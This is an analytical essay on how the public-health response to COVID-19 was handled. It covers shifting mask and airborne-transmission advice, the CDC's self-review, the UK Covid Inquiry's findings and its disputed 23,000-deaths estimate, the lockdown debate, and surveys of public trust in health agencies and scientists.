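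The early advice against masks probably caused only a modest number of infections directly. In the largest trial, Abaluck and colleagues (2021) promoted masks in some of 600 Bangladeshi villages but not in the rest. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by roughly a tenth. A smaller Danish trial found no statistically significant protection for the wearer. These results do not support Adams's flat denial, but they also give little support to officials who later described masks as near-certain protection.

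The CDC reversed itself again in 2021. On 13 May it told vaccinated people that they could stop wearing masks in most indoor places, and on 27 July it asked them to resume in areas with many infections, because they were catching and spreading the new Delta variant. This second reversal is much easier to defend because the virus had changed, but it could look the same as the first to people who remembered it.

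### Airborne spread

Infection-control specialists had long divided exhaled particles into droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and aerosols, which float. They usually drew the line at 5 micrometres. Researchers who study the physics of aerosols put it closer to 100 micrometres, so many of the particles that infection-control specialists expected to fall can hang in the air long enough for someone to inhale them. Distance and handwashing help against droplets, but aerosols build up in a closed room and call for ventilation, filtration and better masks.

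On 28 March 2020, the WHO announced on social media, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." A choir in Washington State had rehearsed on 10 March. Of the 61 people present, 53 became confirmed or probable COVID-19 cases, including the singer who brought the virus, and two died. Close contact and shared snacks might explain some of those infections, but so many are hard to explain unless singers inhaled particles from the air in the room.

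In July 2020 the aerosol scientists Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19* with the support of 239 researchers. The WHO replied within days that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. On 18 September the CDC posted a page describing airborne spread. It withdrew the page three days later, saying that staff had posted a draft by mistake, and on 5 October accepted that such spread sometimes happened. Neither organisation made inhaled particles central to its explanations until spring 2021, and the WHO did not use the word "airborne" on its main public page about transmission until that December.

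The WHO drew its advice largely from specialists in hospital infection control. They had a reasonable case for caution about calling COVID-19 airborne, because diseases accepted as airborne, such as measles, seemed far more contagious than early COVID-19. An official finding of airborne spread would also have implied that health workers everywhere needed high-grade respirators, which were scarce. But the specialists shared an assumption about particle size that people in another field knew to be wrong. Goldman thought a novice would struggle to detect this kind of field-wide bias. The success of distancing could not expose the error, because people standing close to an infected person are exposed to more droplets and more aerosols.

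As a result, shops and schools misdirected their efforts, spending money on disinfecting surfaces and putting up plastic screens while their windows stayed shut. In September 2020 the British government summed up its advice as "Hands, Face, Space". It added "Fresh Air" in March 2021, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist, said as she left the post in 2022 that the organisation should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

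### The CDC's review of itself

Rochelle Walensky, who succeeded Redfield as CDC director in January 2021, ordered the Moving Forward review in April 2022. She gave the main part to Jim Macrae, a senior official from another agency in the health department, who interviewed about 120 people inside and outside the CDC. On 17 August she told staff that in the agency's big moment "our performance did not reliably meet expectations", and said its public mistakes included testing, data and communications.

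The review found that the CDC had been slow to release data and scientific findings, and its guidance was confusing and hard to use. Staff moved in and out of emergency posts so quickly that the agency lost what they had learned. Scientists advanced their careers by publishing papers, so they had little reason to release an early answer that might help a county health officer the same week. Walensky proposed to share findings sooner, write plainer guidance, keep people in emergency posts longer and reward practical work.

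This list is candid for an agency writing about itself, but it describes habits rather than decisions. The public summary did not establish who had released the test kit despite the failed check, or why the CDC withdrew its page on airborne spread. An agency can accept that its culture is too slow without anyone having to defend a particular choice. Walensky was only partly judging her own conduct, since the test kit and the first mask advice dated from Redfield's time, though the mask guidance of May 2021 was hers. The inspector general's auditors, who worked outside the CDC, identified specific gaps in procedure and recommended ways to fix them. The CDC described work that it said would meet their recommendations, but neither accepted nor rejected them.

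### Britain, January to March 2020

SAGE held its first meeting on the new virus on 22 January 2020. The British government's planning already included a worst case in which 80 per cent of the population caught it. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chaired the Inquiry, called February "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report*, the statement presenting her findings. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, noted that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March.

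The scientists also made mistakes. They underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, partly because the country could test so few people. Containment had failed by 12 March, but they did not advise a change because they did not know how many people were infected. BBC News reports that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait for the WHO, and that Hallett thought this was wrong.

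Until mid-March, the plan was to slow the epidemic and spread it over the summer. Advisers thought they could keep case numbers manageable by introducing restrictions step by step. The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, later told the Inquiry that they had been "wrong" to think they could control the epidemic so precisely, BBC News reported. On 13 March he spoke on the radio about building up some herd immunity, meaning enough people would become immune to stop the virus spreading easily. Two days later the health secretary, Matt Hancock, wrote that herd immunity was not the government's goal. The public could not have worked out the policy from these statements.

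By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated. On 16 March ministers advised people to avoid social contact and to isolate if anyone in their household had symptoms, and on 23 March they ordered a lockdown. Hallett concluded that the lockdown was justified by then and should have come a week earlier. She also thought that introducing the voluntary measures sooner might have shortened the lockdown or avoided it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* applies the phrase "too little, too late" to all four UK governments.

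Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, accused the Inquiry of rewriting history and said the experts had "advised us to do almost nothing", as reported in BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. He has a point about the weeks before 13 March, and Hallett's findings support part of it, but his account fits the rest of the year much less well. On 4 July 2020 the government lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was risky. In August it subsidised restaurant meals under a scheme that ministers devised without any scientific advice. In the autumn it did not impose a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, and infections forced a longer one in November. Hallett called the repetition of the spring's mistakes "inexcusable". The scientists therefore share responsibility for the delay in March, but ministers were mainly responsible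 for the delay in the autumn.

### How well the scientific advice worked

Hallett judged that SAGE had worked well and did not need fundamental change. The faults she found were mostly in who took part, what ministers asked the advisers and how the advisers reported their answers.

Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of participants from people they knew to be experienced. Vallance accepted that choosing people who were already "known" reduced diversity. Leon Danon, a participant in the modelling group, said that researchers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated it and that its advice was less robust as a result. Whitty warned that a committee could also be too large for its members to challenge one another properly.

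The selection could also go wrong for trivial reasons. SAGE invited the Welsh government's chief scientific adviser, who did not attend because health was outside his remit. His colleague responsible for health asked to join and first attended on 11 February, three weeks after the meetings began. Scotland set up its own advisory group, partly because Scottish ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly, but Scotland's chief medical officer went to only 8 of its 40 meetings in 2020.

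Ministers did not make their aims clear to the scientists, and this had serious consequences in March. The modeller John Edmunds told Hallett that his group was slow to work out the effects of a lockdown because it was unclear whether "such radical measures were politically acceptable". The scientists avoided studying an option they thought politicians would refuse, so ministers received no detailed analysis of the policy they adopted two weeks later. This behaviour resembles the pandering that Maskin and Tirole describe, though no one had threatened the scientists with dismissal and they were guessing at ministers' views rather than the public's.

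SAGE's minutes gave ministers a single agreed view, as a review of the 2009 influenza pandemic had recommended. A unified statement is easier to use than a transcript of an argument, and producing one added little time, at most two days by one participant's estimate. But the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the scientists were. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, thought that presenting one view gave ministers too few options and steered them towards a particular course. Whitty replied that he and Vallance had described the range of opinion in person, and that officials could watch the meetings. That helped only people who heard those briefings or watched the meetings, and someone who later read the minutes to see whether the experts had disagreed would have been misled.

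Ministers received far less advice on the costs of restrictions. Hallett found little evidence that any of the four governments gave its decision-makers substantial economic modelling, and the economic advice they did get was much less public than SAGE's. In a passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry connects this difference in openness to the slogan "following the science". Because the public could see only the scientific advice and heard ministers invoke it constantly, people could easily believe that SAGE alone was making the decisions. The slogan gave ministers political cover, but Hallett thinks this belief may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some scientists received.

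The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports that 166 people testified, including former prime ministers and first ministers. Only a few of the 19 recommendations concern science. Hallett wants the Government Office for Science to keep a register of experts, refreshed through open calls for applications, and to invite all three devolved governments to SAGE from the start of an emergency. She also recommends expert groups on economic and social effects, clearer decision-making structures, plainer rules for the public, closer attention to people a decision might harm, and time limits and regular reports to parliament on emergency powers. The UK government (2026) published its formal response on 25 March.

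The Inquiry published three more reports in 2026: in March on healthcare, in April on vaccines and treatments, and in July on buying equipment (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry Module Reports*). In the healthcare report, Hallett concluded that health services "came close to collapse" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *We coped, but only just*, 2026). She expects to finish by summer 2027, more than seven years after the first wave.

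### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020 if the lockdown had come a week earlier. It comes from a model that Knock and colleagues at Imperial College published in 2021. They divided the population by age and region and simulated how people moved from susceptible to infected, and then to recovery, hospital or death. They adjusted the rate of transmission over time until the model reproduced the records of hospital admissions, deaths and antibody tests. Then they moved the fall in transmission a week earlier and ran the model again.

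Locking down earlier has a large effect because infections grow exponentially. If they double every week, a lockdown that begins a week sooner starts with half as many infected people, and roughly half as many deaths follow. British infections were doubling faster than that in mid-March, so a reduction in deaths of about half is not surprising. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how fast the epidemic was still growing just before 23 March, and therefore on how much people had already changed their behaviour.

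Knock and colleagues estimated that deaths in the first wave would have fallen from 48,600 to 25,600, but their 95 per cent interval for the lower figure ran from 15,900 to 38,400. Even if all the model's assumptions were right, the reduction could have been between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. The Inquiry's executive summary gave only the central figure and stated that modelling had "established" it.

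In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to this wording in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It had checked with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College modeller who gave the figure to the Inquiry, and learned that the model moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the lockdown. The 23,000 therefore measures the effect of introducing both a week sooner. It cannot show how many deaths an earlier lockdown alone would have prevented, although the executive summary presented it that way and most newspapers understood it that way.

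The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" had been too definite, that the full report used more careful language, and that Knock and colleagues' paper had not made the point about voluntary measures clear. He defended the conclusion about timing, which the regulator had not questioned, saying it rested on all the evidence and not on one model. Outsiders thus corrected the Inquiry, itself an outside investigator, within three months, and the exchange led it to introduce stricter checks on the statistics in its summaries.

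A deeper objection is that infections may have been falling before the lockdown. The statistician Simon Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that fatal infections had probably begun to decline before 23 March. If so, voluntary changes in behaviour caused much of the decline. Knock and colleagues, who used more kinds of data, found that only the lockdown brought the epidemic consistently under control. Both analyses infer infections from events that happened weeks later, so small changes in the assumed delays can move the estimated turning point from one side of 23 March to the other.

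The central estimate covers only the first wave. Some people an earlier lockdown would have saved might have caught the virus the following winter, and the Inquiry does not claim that locking down earlier would have cut the total of 227,000 British deaths by the same amount.

The people who argue about the figure also have positions to protect. Ferguson took part in SAGE, and his team's projections in March 2020 helped persuade the government to act. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023) gave the Inquiry a long account of his models and their uncertainty, but an investigator who relies on him for her main number is partly relying on an incumbent. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two of the figure's most prominent critics, had opposed lockdowns for years before GB News reported their attack on it in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been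 saved*. The regulator's objections are the most useful because it had no stake in the policy.

### What documents can and cannot settle

Minutes and emails are good evidence of what officials knew on a given day. They show that on 12 March advisers did not understand how far the virus had spread, and that they began to understand it on 13 March. Investigators can use these records to judge whether a decision was reasonable given the information available, which reduces hindsight bias but does not remove it. An investigator who knows that the virus became a catastrophe will read the warnings of February differently from an official who had seen several alarms come to nothing. Hallett acknowledged that ministers often had no good option.

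Documents cannot show what would have happened under another policy. All four UK governments locked down on the same day in March, so they offer no comparison for the most important decision. They diverged in the autumn, when Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown, while England waited and then locked down. Acting early may have helped Scotland, but it also differed from England in population density and in how widespread the virus already was. Finding out whether restrictions worked requires comparing many places, and the American dispute centres on that comparison.

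### The dispute over who failed

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Hallett's. They think governments did too much, for too long, on too little evidence, and that experts who should have objected helped silence the people who did.

Macedo and Lee begin with the plans that existed before the pandemic. In 2019 the WHO reviewed non-pharmaceutical measures against influenza, such as masks, distancing and school closures, and rated the evidence for most of them as weak. It advised against quarantining people who had only been exposed to the virus, and against closing borders except in extraordinary circumstances. Planners had also warned that long closures would do social and economic harm. Then China locked down Wuhan, a WHO mission praised the result in February 2020, and within weeks much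 of the world had adopted measures the planners had doubted. Macedo and Lee found no new body of evidence that could justify such a rapid change.

Their critics reply that the plans were written for influenza, which passes from one person to the next in about three days. The original coronavirus took about five, which gave contact tracers and quarantine a better chance. Hallett's first report, in 2024, also found Britain's influenza plan outdated and poorly suited to what happened. But she criticised that plan partly for neglecting the economic and social consequences of a response, which is close to Macedo and Lee's own complaint. Even if the plans were wrong about the virus, they could still have been right about the harm of closing schools.

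Their case is mainly about the harm done by pandemic restrictions. The most influential advisers were infectious disease specialists, who measured success by infections and deaths. Most advisers and journalists could work at home, and professionals who could do so bore less of the burden than shop workers and children. American schools in many Democratic-led areas stayed closed or partly closed well into 2021, long after most European countries had reopened theirs. Pupils who spent the longest in remote teaching generally fell furthest behind.

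Macedo and Lee also argue that leading scientists discouraged dissent, with the Great Barrington Declaration as their main example. Their argument requires only that focused protection deserved a serious answer, not that it would have worked. Collins's private request for a published rebuttal of "fringe" colleagues is evidence that he wanted to defeat the proposal before he had debated it. Yet the dissenters had real influence on governments, despite hostility from their profession. The declaration's authors met Azar, the US health secretary, on 5 October 2020, the day after they signed it. In Britain, Gupta and Heneghan had put their case to Johnson on 20 September, one day before SAGE recommended the circuit breaker that he then declined to impose.

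The Great Barrington Declaration had two serious weaknesses. It had no detailed plan for protecting the millions of older people who lived with younger relatives or depended on carers who went home each night. It was also badly timed, because healthy people would have caught the virus in the months just before vaccines arrived. Pfizer reported on 9 November 2020 that its vaccine worked. The three authors could not have known that date, but large trials were already in their last stage, and people who avoided infection until 2021 had a chance of being vaccinated first. One of the three, Jay Bhattacharya, later became head of the NIH.

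Macedo and Lee compared American states to test whether restrictions worked. Most states issued stay-at-home orders in spring 2020, but Democratic-leaning states kept theirs longer and kept more schools closed than Republican-leaning states did. The two groups had similar COVID-19 death rates until vaccines arrived. After that, death rates were higher in Republican-leaning states, where fewer people got vaccinated. Macedo and Lee argue that if longer restrictions had saved many lives, a difference should have appeared in the first year.

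The comparison is too simple to show that the measures failed. Many of the deaths in New York and New Jersey came from infections caught before any order took effect, and those deaths count against the restrictive states. Governments also tend to impose restrictions where the outbreak is worst, which makes restrictions look useless or even harmful. People in states without orders also stayed home when they heard hospitals were filling up.

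Studies that try to deal with these problems disagree, though less than the public argument would suggest.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flaxman and colleagues (2020) | 11 European countries up to May 2020, against a modelled epidemic without measures | About 3.1 million deaths avoided |
| Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2022, later revised) | A pooled analysis of studies of the spring 2020 lockdowns | Deaths lower by a few per cent at most |
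| Bollyky and colleagues (2023) | US states from January 2020 to July 2022, adjusted for age and illness | Mandates went with fewer infections, and vaccination with fewer deaths |
| Ruhm (2024) | US states from July 2020 to June 2022 | Excess deaths 10 to 21 per cent lower if all states had matched the ten strictest |

Flaxman and colleagues produced the largest estimate because they assumed that people would have carried on as normal without government measures. That is hard to believe, since people were already seeing the news from Italy. Herby, Jonung and Hanke asked how much lockdowns added to what people did voluntarily, and critics objected to their choice of studies and the weight they gave to a few of them. Ruhm left out the chaotic first months and so avoided the problem of New York. His result is the most direct reply to Macedo and Lee, since it implies more than 100,000 lives saved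 over two years. However, he found the benefits mainly in mask and vaccine requirements. He found little sign that closing schools had helped, so he largely agrees with Macedo and Lee on the policy they criticise most.

Defenders of the agencies and advisers can also reply that politicians made the decisions. In the United States, governors closed schools and businesses, and the CDC could not compel them to. In Britain, the decisions belonged to Johnson and his ministers, although the cabinet was often left out. Macedo and Lee accept much of this and blame politicians, journalists and academics as well as health officials. But a minister has less choice than his legal powers suggest when his scientists give him one agreed opinion, with the minority view removed, and he has no comparable analysis of costs.

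The two camps agree on more than their conclusions imply. Few on either side now defend the length of American school closures, and both credit vaccines with saving many lives. Hallett, Macedo and Lee all want governments to hear from a wider range of experts, weigh economic and social harm openly and admit uncertainty. They also have some common ground on lockdowns. Hallett does not advocate them as a policy, and she argues that prompt voluntary measures in early March 2020 might have made the first one unnecessary. People who believe lockdowns did more harm than good therefore have as much reason as anyone to regret the lost month that led to it.

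## Surveys: trust in health agencies from 2020 to early 2025

Americans' opinion of the CDC fell steeply between 2019 and 2022, then changed little for about three years. Polls consistently show this pattern, but their estimates of how many people still trust the agency differ. In September 2024, 40 per cent of Americans thought it was doing a good job, yet six months later 77 per cent trusted its health recommendations.

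### Five questions about one agency

The polling company Gallup has the longest series. It asks people whether the CDC is doing an excellent, good, only fair or poor job (Gallup, 2024), and *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports the results since 2003. Melchinger, Omer and colleagues (2025) asked four separate samples how much confidence they had in various health bodies, in *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024*. Harvard researchers ask whether people trust the CDC's recommendations, and *One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 2026) compiles their results.

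KFF, a health-policy research organisation, has asked separately whether people trust the CDC as a source of reliable information (KFF, *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC*, 2025) and whether they trust its recommendations (Goforth, *Trust in government health agencies continues to erode, often along partisan lines*, 2025).

| Survey | What people rated | Samples of US adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
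| Gallup | The job the CDC is doing | Telephone polls, with about 700 people rating each agency in 2024 | Excellent or good: 64% in 2019, 40% in 2021, 41% in 2022 and 2023, 40% in 2024 |
| Melchinger and colleagues | Confidence in the CDC, from 1 to 5 | Online panel: 718 people in February 2020, 672 in May 2020, 856 in June 2022, 828 in September 2024 | 4 or 5: 82%, 68%, 56%, 60% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation | Trust in the CDC's recommendations for improving health | Online and telephone: 4,208 people in February 2022, 1,430 in July 2023, 1,632 in November 2023, 3,343 in March 2025 | A great deal or somewhat: 74%, 77%, 78%, 77% |
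| KFF, information | Trust in the CDC for reliable information about vaccines and other topics | National polls from March 2020 | 85% at the start of the pandemic |
| Goforth, reporting KFF | Trust in the CDC to make the right health recommendations | National polls in June 2023 and early 2025 | A great deal or a fair amount: 66%, 61% |

The numbers differ partly because the surveys used different questions. Gallup asks people to rate the CDC's performance. Someone who remembers the failed test kit may rate the CDC's work as poor and still follow its advice on measles. That person would count as trusting under Harvard's question, which comes closest to measuring willingness to rely on the agency. KFF's first question concerns the reliability of the CDC's information, and its subject has changed over time, since no coronavirus vaccine existed in March 2020. Answers to a question on a more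 distant subject can show almost none of the fall in trust. *Consumer Confidence in the Responsible Use of Digital Health Data* found that confidence in the CDC to handle people's digital health data responsibly fell by only 4.3 percentage points between 2020 and 2022.

The answer options also affect the results. Harvard and KFF both asked about trust in the CDC's recommendations in early 2025, but Harvard's trust figure was 16 points higher. Harvard's second-best answer was "somewhat", while KFF's was "a fair amount", which is probably harder to agree to. Gallup's third answer, "only fair", sounds like a criticism, and Gallup doesn't count it as positive.

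*Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* (SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues, 2023) analyses Harvard's first survey in more detail. It reports that 37 per cent of respondents trusted the CDC's recommendations a great deal, half of the 74 per cent in the table, which combines the two positive answers. The paper cites research showing that the top answer alone predicts behaviour such as vaccination better than the combined figure does. The 37 per cent is therefore the better guide to whether people will act on advice. About a quarter of respondents trusted the CDC little or not at all, and that share is a more useful estimate of how many people have given up on the agency.

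Small differences between survey results mean very little. Harvard researchers have published two figures for November 2023, 78 per cent in the 2026 compilation and 75 per cent, from a larger sample, in *Trust and 2024 Public Priorities for the CDC and State Health Departments* (SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues, 2024). The rise from 56 to 60 per cent that Melchinger and colleagues recorded was not statistically significant. Their respondents all belonged to a commercial survey panel, which *Perceptions of the adult US population regarding the novel coronavirus outbreak*, the report on their first survey, lists as a possible source of bias. The falls of 24 points in Gallup's series and 26 in Melchinger and colleagues' are far too large for sampling error to explain.

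### When the fall happened

Harvard's polls began in February 2022, after most of the decline in trust, and their figures were stable. Gallup's ratings were just as flat from 2021 onwards. The Harvard polls therefore show that trust had stopped falling, but not that it survived the pandemic intact.

Melchinger and colleagues have the best evidence on timing because they ran their first survey on 4 to 7 February 2020, when few Americans had any reason to judge the CDC's handling of the virus. By 6 May, high confidence had fallen by 14 of the eventual 26 points. By then the CDC's test kit had failed and the agency had reversed its advice on masks, but the long school closures, the vaccines and the vaccine mandates came later, so they can explain at most the remaining 12 points. Four surveys are too few to tie the first 14 points to any particular event.

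In the same surveys, confidence in some other agencies changed differently from confidence in the CDC. High confidence in the NIH fell by 25 points between February 2020 and June 2022, but confidence in the FDA hardly changed over the whole period. This difference would be odd if people had blamed agencies according to fault, since the FDA contributed to the testing delay. People may instead have judged the institutions they saw most, and the NIH employed Fauci, who was often on television. Confidence in local health departments rose by 19 points between 2022 and 2024 and ended higher than before the pandemic.

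The CDC's positive rating fell from 60 to 50 per cent during the Ebola outbreak of 2014, according to Gallup's *Americans' Ratings of CDC Down After Ebola Crisis*, but recovered to 66 per cent by 2017. No similar recovery followed COVID-19. Gallup's rating stayed at 40 or 41 per cent for the two years after Walensky's Moving Forward review, so reform by the agency's own leaders brought no visible gain in public opinion. This is weak evidence about the reform, because ratings might have fallen further without it and most people had probably never heard of it.

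### Party and presidency

Republicans account for nearly all of the fall in Gallup's series. The share of Republicans and people who lean Republican who rated the CDC's work as excellent or good fell from 70 per cent in 2019 to 16 per cent in 2021. This group makes up slightly under half of American adults. If its share is 45 per cent, its 54-point fall lowers the national figure by about 24 points, which is the whole of the drop from 64 to 40, so everyone else's ratings can hardly have changed on balance. In 2024, 65 per cent of Democrats and 19 per cent of Republicans gave a positive rating, a gap of 46 points.

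KFF found a similar split on its information question. Republicans' trust fell from 90 per cent in March 2020 to 40 per cent in September 2023, while Democrats' trust stayed high throughout Joe Biden's presidency.

These figures alone cannot separate the pandemic's effect on Republicans' ratings of the CDC from the effect of a change of president. Gallup has no rating of the agency for 2020, and Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump in January 2021, so Republicans were rating the CDC under their own party's president in 2019 and under a Democratic president in 2021.

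Some evidence suggests that the change of president mattered. Federal Times' *Public warms to FBI, CIA, remains cool to other agencies, Gallup says* reports that the ratings of eight federal agencies fell in 2021, some by as much as 20 points, and most of these agencies had little to do with health. In the Ebola year, by contrast, Gallup found no decline for any of the eight other agencies it had also rated the year before. After Trump returned in 2025, supporters of the two parties also switched positions on whether the CDC deserved trust.

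Other evidence suggests that the pandemic caused much of the decline. The CDC's loss of 24 points was the largest that Gallup (2024) had recorded for any agency between two readings. Apart from the Ebola year, the CDC's national rating had stayed between 60 and 66 per cent under George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Trump. Earlier changes of president may have moved the parties in opposite directions without changing the average, but in 2021 ratings among Democrats did not rise enough to offset the fall among Republicans. More than half of the decline that Melchinger and colleagues measured took place while Trump was still president. The most plausible explanation is that the pandemic made the CDC a partisan subject, and that trust in it then depended much more than before on which party was in charge.

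Many Republicans seem to have thought the CDC had performed badly but would still take some of its advice. In March 2025, 63 per cent of Republicans told the Harvard pollsters that they trusted its recommendations at least somewhat, compared with 92 per cent of Democrats. The Republican figure was 44 points above Gallup's 19 per cent rating from half a year earlier. The new administration, which had been in office for two months, may explain part of that gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

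### The reasons people gave

SteelFisher and colleagues (2023) also used the February 2022 survey to ask people why they did or did not trust an agency. They randomly assigned each respondent to answer about the CDC, their state health department or their local one. In the CDC group, 42 per cent trusted the agency a great deal for accurate information about COVID-19, and they rated whether each of ten possible reasons was a major reason for their trust. The rest did the same with reasons for not trusting it more.

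Among people with high trust in the CDC, 94 per cent cited its use of valid research as a reason and 92 per cent cited its experts. Only 49 per cent said it had done a good job of controlling the virus. Among people with less trust, 74 per cent cited political influence and 73 per cent cited conflicting recommendations. The least trusting people had more complaints, some of which differed from those of other respondents.

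| Major reason for not trusting the CDC more | Trusted it somewhat | Not very much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political influence on its recommendations | 61% | 84% | 91% |
| Too many conflicting recommendations | 60% | 87% | 86% |
| Private-sector influence | 48% | 62% | 81% |
| Inconsistency in following valid research | 32% | 65% | 76% |
| Restrictions that went too far | 24% | 51% | 76% |

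These complaints are more about honesty and goodwill than competence, which makes them harder for incumbents to answer. But people who complained about political influence could have meant opposite things. Some may have been thinking of the Trump administration's pressure on the CDC in 2020, and others of the 2021 guidance on schools, which critics thought favoured teachers' unions. SteelFisher and colleagues did not break the answers down by party.

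The list of reasons also left out technical mistakes and misleading statements, so the survey cannot show how much the test kit or the first mask advice reduced trust. The closest option, conflicting recommendations, does not separate the mask reversal of 2020 from those of 2021.

SteelFisher and colleagues conclude that health leaders can keep the public's trust without containing an outbreak immediately, if they give clear advice and supply things like tests and vaccines. This goes further than their data allow, because they asked only people who still trusted the agency a great deal after two years of the pandemic why they trusted it. Anyone who had lost trust because the virus spread was in the other group, where 35 per cent gave a lack of action as a major reason for their lower trust. The CDC paid for the survey and employed two of the nine authors, though respondents did not know it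 was involved.

In the November 2023 survey, 71 per cent of people with no trust in the CDC said that preventing chronic diseases such as cancer and diabetes should be one of its top priorities, but only 15 per cent said the same of controlling COVID-19. The percentages are rough because this group had just 100 people. They suggest that many people in the group objected to the agency's work on infectious disease but would have kept the rest of its work.

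### Physicians and hospitals

In the largest survey of trust in medicine during the pandemic, trust in physicians and hospitals fell even more steeply than trust in the CDC. Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 443,455 Americans in 24 rounds. The share with "a lot" of trust in them fell from 71.5 per cent in April 2020 to 40.1 per cent in January 2024, with declines in every social group the researchers examined.

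That headline exaggerates the loss, partly because it counts only people with a lot of trust. Of the 50,548 respondents in spring and summer 2023, 42 per cent had a lot of trust, 47 per cent had some, and 11 per cent had little or none. The comparison also starts in April 2020, when trust was unusually high. Perlis and colleagues note that the share of Americans who thought doctors had high ethical standards jumped from 65 per cent in 2019 to 77 per cent in 2020. By 2023 that share was well below its 2019 level, so the fall was more than the end of a temporary surge. It also continued an older trend. *Diverging trajectories of trust in healthcare and on-line information seeking* reports that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the people running medicine fell by about 13 points between 1990 and 2022.

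Perlis and colleagues also changed their question. Until August 2022 they asked whether people trusted physicians and hospitals to handle the coronavirus outbreak properly, and from then on whether people trusted them "to do what is right". To check whether this mattered, they put both versions to 4,001 people and found a strong correlation of 0.76. But a correlation shows only that people who score high on one version tend to score high on the other. If everyone had answered exactly one step lower on the new version, the correlation would have been perfect and the average would still have dropped. Trust fell both before and after the change, so the new wording cannot explain all of the decline.

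People have much more confidence in their own doctors. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has asked a national sample about their own healthcare providers since April 2021, and Rozansky (2026) reports in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* that confidence has stayed high throughout. Melchinger and colleagues found that confidence in people's own doctors was only 6 points lower in 2024 than in early 2020.

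These results are compatible with those of Perlis and colleagues, who asked about physicians and hospitals together and as a class. When they asked 200 people with low trust why they felt that way, 35 per cent said that money came before patients and 27.5 per cent cited poor or negligent care. Someone can believe these things about American hospitals and still trust the doctor she has seen for ten years. O'Neill's objection to polls about whole classes of people applies here, because patients act mostly on their view of one doctor.

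Perlis and colleagues also found that in 2023, 86 per cent of people with a lot of trust had been vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with 68 per cent of the others. Differences in age, income, education and party did not explain the gap. Among people who were unvaccinated in one survey and also answered the next, those with a lot of trust were more likely to get vaccinated in between. Vaccination cannot have produced their trust, which came first, but something else could have produced both. People with good insurance who see a doctor regularly may trust doctors more and also have more chances to get a vaccine, and the surveys did not measure insurance or doctor visits.

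### Scientists in 68 countries

The American figures do not reflect a worldwide collapse of trust in science. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people conducted between November 2022 and August 2023. Respondents answered twelve questions about scientists' competence, integrity, goodwill and openness to other views, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.62, and no country's average was low.

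People everywhere thought better of scientists' competence than of their motives. While 78 per cent considered scientists qualified to do important research, only 57 per cent thought most scientists were honest, and 56 per cent thought most cared about people's well-being. Just 42 per cent thought scientists paid attention to others' views. American complaints about the CDC were similar, in that they were seldom mainly about its expertise.

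Liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did in the United States and several other Western countries. Cologna and colleagues found no credible relationship between political orientation and trust in scientists in 48 countries, and in parts of Eastern Europe, South-East Asia and Africa right-leaning people trusted scientists more. They suggest that what party leaders say about scientists may matter more than ideology, which fits the timing of the American swings. They also found no clear relationship between a country's trust in its government and its trust in scientists, which gives little support to the early fear that contempt for politicians would spread to scientists. But this finding compares countries. Within one country, people's opinion of a president can still affect their opinion of an agency, as seems to have happened in the United States.

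Cologna and colleagues surveyed each country only once, after the worst of the pandemic, so they cannot show whether trust had fallen. Comparisons between the countries need particular care, because statistical checks did not establish that people in different countries use the scale the same way. The survey also asked about scientists in general, defined to include economists and historians. Many Americans hold a good opinion of scientists and a poor one of the CDC. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that Americans still had more confidence in scientists than in most other groups in 2023.

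### Trust and infection rates

Governments care about trust mainly because they expect it to save lives in an epidemic. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, looked for evidence of this in 177 countries and territories. They estimated the share of people in each who had caught the virus by the end of September 2021, and adjusted for factors governments could not readily control, such as season, altitude, national income and population density. They then compared the adjusted rates with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society.

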